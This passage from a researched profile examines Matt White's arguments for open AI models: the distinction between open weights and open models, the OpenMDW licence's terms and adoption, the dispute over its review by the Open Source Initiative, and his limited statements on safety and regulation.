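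His posts as chief technology officer of the PyTorch Foundation and Global CTO of AI at the Linux Foundation are much more certain. Stanford OpenLab listed both, but not the agentic title, when it advertised a seminar with him. The PyTorch Foundation's *AMD Advancing AI*, a notice for a talk on 22 July 2026, still listed him as the foundation's chief technology officer. The talk was about making AI cheaper to run, for instance by choosing models of the right size for each task and reusing earlier results. There is no sign that he has left either post since, so he most likely still holds both as of December 2026.

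## What White argues about open models, licensing and AI risk

White's public case for open AI started with a claim about who controls it. In the December 2023 keynote that VentureBeat covered, he said he wanted AI's benefits and knowledge to reach many people instead of a few. In June 2025, while he ran the PyTorch Foundation, he also argued in the abstract of a talk in Denver that AI had advanced so quickly because researchers shared their work (White, 2025). His examples were the paper that introduced the transformer and OpenAI's release of its early language model GPT-2.

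The transformer is a good example, since Google's researchers published the design and OpenAI built its models on it. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019 because it worried about misuse, so that example supports caution about as well as it supports openness.

The history also supports a narrower claim than the one about control, which is that openness spreads the use of AI much further than the ability to build it. Anyone with suitable hardware can run and adapt an open model, but training a leading model from scratch takes huge amounts of money and chips.

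### Open weights and open models

White argues that a model isn't open just because it has open weights, meaning that people can download its trained parameters. In his July 2025 talk in Berlin, *The Open Future of AI: Beyond Open Weights*, he relied on the Model Openness Framework's distinction between openness and completeness, according to the organiser's outline.

A downloadable model can fall short of being open because its licence is restrictive or because the release is incomplete. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* explains that the licence for Meta's Llama restricts commercial use above a certain number of users. A model whose weights are under Apache 2.0 has an open licence, but it is incomplete if its training code and data are unpublished.

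White returned to the subject in a podcast after he became the Linux Foundation's Global CTO of AI. According to Video Highlight's *What Silicon Valley Doesn't Know About China's AI Labs*, a machine-made summary of the podcast, he called Llama's licence restrictive. He reportedly said that a business needs at least the model and its weights, while true openness also includes datasets, training code and benchmarks. He had just visited DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese labs, and found them more transparent about their research than American ones. The summary paraphrases him, but its account of openness fits his earlier arguments.

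### Why a model might need its own licence

In May 2025, White argued for a new kind of licence in *The Open Source Legacy and AI's Licensing Challenge* (White, 2025). He began with the contents of a model release, which can include code, weights, data and documents. Several kinds of legal right may apply to these, and the rights vary by country. Copyright protects code and written documents, trade secret law protects information that a company keeps confidential, and the European Union has a separate right that protects databases.

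The standard open source licences were written for software. The MIT licence, for instance, gives permission to use, copy and change "software", and it is unclear whether a file of model weights counts. Copyright may not apply to weights at all. Michael Dolan, who heads legal programmes at the Linux Foundation, told TechTarget that a weights file is "basically data". If he is right, users don't need a copyright licence for the weights, and having one doesn't tell them whether some other right restricts them.

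White argued that companies had responded by writing their own licences, which were often restrictive and incompatible with one another. He wanted one standard licence for models, as familiar as MIT or Apache 2.0 is for software.

The description of the problem is sound, but it doesn't follow that models need a new licence. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that it is "fairly straightforward" to apply the more permissive software licences to models. DeepSeek has moved from its own licence to the MIT licence. Brian Behlendorf, a founder of the Apache web server project, suggested in June 2025 that a guide to using the existing licences might have been enough.

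The practical argument for a new licence is stronger than the legal one. The Model Openness Framework was awkward to use because producers had to match licences to components. A single licence file that covers everything removes that work, whether or not the legal gap ever causes trouble in court.

### What OpenMDW permits

The Open Model, Data and Weights licence (OpenMDW) came out in spring 2025. Amazon, Meta, IBM and Microsoft contributed to it, according to the Linux Foundation's *Why We Built the OpenMDW License* (2025). A lab can use it to publish a model's weights, the code that runs the model and a model card.

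The start-up may change the model, build a product on it and charge for the product. The licence covers the lab's copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights in the material. If the start-up passes on any of that material, it must include the licence text and keep the notices of copyright and origin. It does not have to publish its own changes.

The licence puts no conditions on text or images that the start-up produces with the model, not even a duty to credit the lab. White called this "a major innovation". Behlendorf thought it hardly needed stating, because nobody thinks a word processor's licence covers the letters people write with it. But some model licences do restrict outputs, so stating this explicitly is useful even if it only removes a doubt.

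The licence also has a patent clause. The start-up loses its rights to the material if it sues anyone claiming that the model infringes a patent, unless the other side sued first. Clauses like this discourage companies from using shared material while suing others for using it.

The lab in this example published no training data, and OpenMDW does not require it to. The licence applies only to what a producer chooses to release under it. White (2025) had promoted this as an advantage in the abstract of a talk that March, promising innovation "without mandating the release of all model elements".

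The lab also promises nothing about other people's rights. If an author claims that the weights infringe a book's copyright, the start-up must deal with that risk itself. Behlendorf found this the licence's most striking feature and considered it worrying. A programmer can usually rewrite a few lines of infringing code, but a user without the training data cannot remove a book and retrain the model. Apache 2.0 and MIT do not protect users from such claims either, so OpenMDW mostly makes an existing risk more explicit.

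White was the most visible advocate of OpenMDW and may well have shaped the idea, since it grew out of his work on the Model Openness Framework. BEYOND Expo calls him "the architect" of the licence, which probably overstates his role. When the Linux Foundation later submitted the licence for outside review, Dolan (2026), in *For Approval*, named his colleague Steve Winslow as its "primary editor" and coordinator of the drafters.

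### Adoption, and a wider clause on lawsuits

White told TFiR in June 2025, "We just need that first adopter." By August 2026, the Linux Foundation knew of at least eight organisations that had released models under version 1.0, including IBM and the University of Luxembourg. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, used it for its Seed-X models.

The bigger step came on 28 May 2026, when the Linux Foundation (2026) released version 1.1 and NVIDIA announced that it would use the licence for future releases in four model families. By mid-August, NVIDIA had applied it to 19 models, and the American developer Arcee AI had moved six of its Trinity models to it. These are few compared with the roughly 5,000 models that developers upload to Hugging Face each day, by Osborne's count. NVIDIA's choice matters more than the number of models because the company had previously used its own licence terms.

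The one important change in version 1.1 is that suing over copyright now also ends a user's licence. Dolan said that NVIDIA's earlier licence inspired the change, and that a company releasing a model is much more likely to face a copyright claim over its training data than a patent claim. He thinks nobody should rely on a licence to a model while arguing in court that the model is unlawful.

Dolan submitted version 1.1 to the Open Source Initiative for approval on 13 August 2026. Most of the argument that followed was about the new clause. Fontana (2026), in *For Approval*, imagined a programmer who believes that a company trained a model on her code without permission. If she sues over the model, she also loses her licence to any separate software that came with it. He later found a real example, an NVIDIA release that included a general tool for converting tables, which he thought was unrelated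 to the model.

Dolan replied that she could still sue and win damages, and that she would lose only her own licence to that release. That is fair, but the clause still puts pressure on people who use a model and also have a genuine complaint about it. Pamela Chestek, an open source lawyer, had a broader fear that a producer could end a user's licence because the user had failed to clear everyone else's rights, which is impossible. In *For Approval*, Chestek (2026) would not call the licence acceptable. Dolan answered that the passage on clearing rights is a disclaimer and creates no duty. His reading seems right, though a court would interpret the text for itself.

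The participants were still arguing at the end of August, and the Initiative does not appear to have announced a decision since. The delay is awkward for White, who told TFiR in 2025 that open source AI means platforms, tools and systems under licences the Initiative has approved. By that definition, a model released only under OpenMDW is not yet open source AI.

### Partial releases and the Open Source Initiative's definition

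A company could put OpenMDW on a set of weights, publish nothing else, and let people assume that the whole model is open. The licence's name makes this easier because it includes the word "data" even when the release contains no data.

The Open Source Initiative finished its own definition of open source AI in late 2024, and its *ATO 2026* (2026) still links to version 1.0. The definition requires the weights, the code for training and running the system, and detailed information about the training data, but not the data itself where the producer cannot share it. Behlendorf was therefore wrong to write that the definition requires producers to publish their training data. A release of weights alone would fail the definition and would not earn even the lowest grade under White's framework, though it could still use the OpenMDW license.

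Dolan told TechTarget that developers often have no right to share their training data, so a strict rule would prevent many open releases. White's answer follows from his distinction between openness and completeness. The licence sets out what users may do with the material, and the framework's grade shows how much of the model they have.

That is a coherent answer, and the same objection applies to the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, which do not require data either. But it works only if people check the grade as well as the licence, and partial releases are the norm. Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk looked at 68 models in May 2026 and classed 40 as something other than closed, TechTarget reported, but none met the standard for open source AI. White's system would be more convincing if producers had to display the framework's grade next to the licence.

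### Harmful uses

OpenMDW lets people use a model for any purpose. Someone who uses one to write fraudulent emails may break the criminal law, but they don't break the licence, so the producer cannot withdraw permission on that ground. Osborne compared OpenMDW with MIT, Apache 2.0 and OpenRAIL, a family of licences for AI models. Of these, only OpenRAIL bars harmful uses.

White left out limits on fields of use for legal clarity, writing that their absence removes "ambiguity for developers and enterprises alike". The Open Source Initiative's rules also bar approved licences from excluding any field of activity, so a ban on military use, for example, would disqualify OpenMDW. Fontana, who has criticised the licence on other grounds, agrees that use restrictions are hard to interpret even when they are well intended.

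None of this addresses the harm itself, and White does not seem to have answered that part of the objection directly. His best reply would be that licence terms do little to stop criminals, who ignore them and are hard to trace. But restrictions can still influence companies that follow their contracts, and they give a producer grounds to act against those that don't. OpenMDW gives up that modest protection in return for simpler terms.

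### Safety, regulation and catastrophic risk

White has said little about AI safety beyond the general claim that openness helps. In his June 2025 abstract, he called open source development "essential for the future of safe and equitable AI". He argued that it makes AI more transparent and lets researchers worldwide work on making systems robust and "aligned with human values". The abstract does not discuss how people might misuse open models.

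He has been more specific about AI agents. In the podcast, according to Video Highlight, he wanted developers to build safety into the protocols and frameworks that connect agents. He preferred hard-coded checks between the user and the model to written instructions that a model might not follow. He also wanted human oversight where necessary, and warned that users can come to harm if they mistake a chatbot for a person. These are sensible engineering precautions against unreliable products, and they apply equally to open and closed models.

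White's clearest statement on regulation concerns the EU AI Act, which WeAreDevelopers, the organiser of the Berlin conference, describes as one of his frequent subjects. The Act exempts providers of general-purpose models from some duties if they use a free and open source licence and publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers from the most capable models. White wrote in May 2025 that OpenMDW was "intended to be fully aligned" with the Act's references to free and open source licences. This is a claim that his licence qualifies, and it doesn't show whether he thinks the Act is a good law.

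He also sat on a five-person panel in Berlin. *Open Source AI, To Foundation Models and Beyond*, the panel outline by Patel, White and colleagues, includes the views that policy should reward open sharing and that openness improves safety, but it does not show which speaker held which view. White appears to have taken no public position on US state AI bills, including California's SB 1047, a safety bill for large models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

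The Linux Foundation has gone much further than White in acknowledging the risks of open models. *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026), a foundation statement that White did not sign, accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Nobody can recall weights after their release, and modified copies can be hard to trace. The foundation still opposed sweeping restrictions and asked governments to target specific, demonstrated harms.

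It mainly argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. It cited a cyberattack on Hugging Face, whose staff could not use closed models to respond and turned to open ones. The argument is strongest for computer security, where defenders can find a flaw and repair it, and weaker for a danger such as biological weapons, where a better model may help an attacker much sooner than it helps anyone build a defence.

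White does not seem to have published any view on catastrophic risk or human extinction from AI. His support for open models doesn't indicate one, because other supporters of open models disagree widely about how dangerous AI could become.
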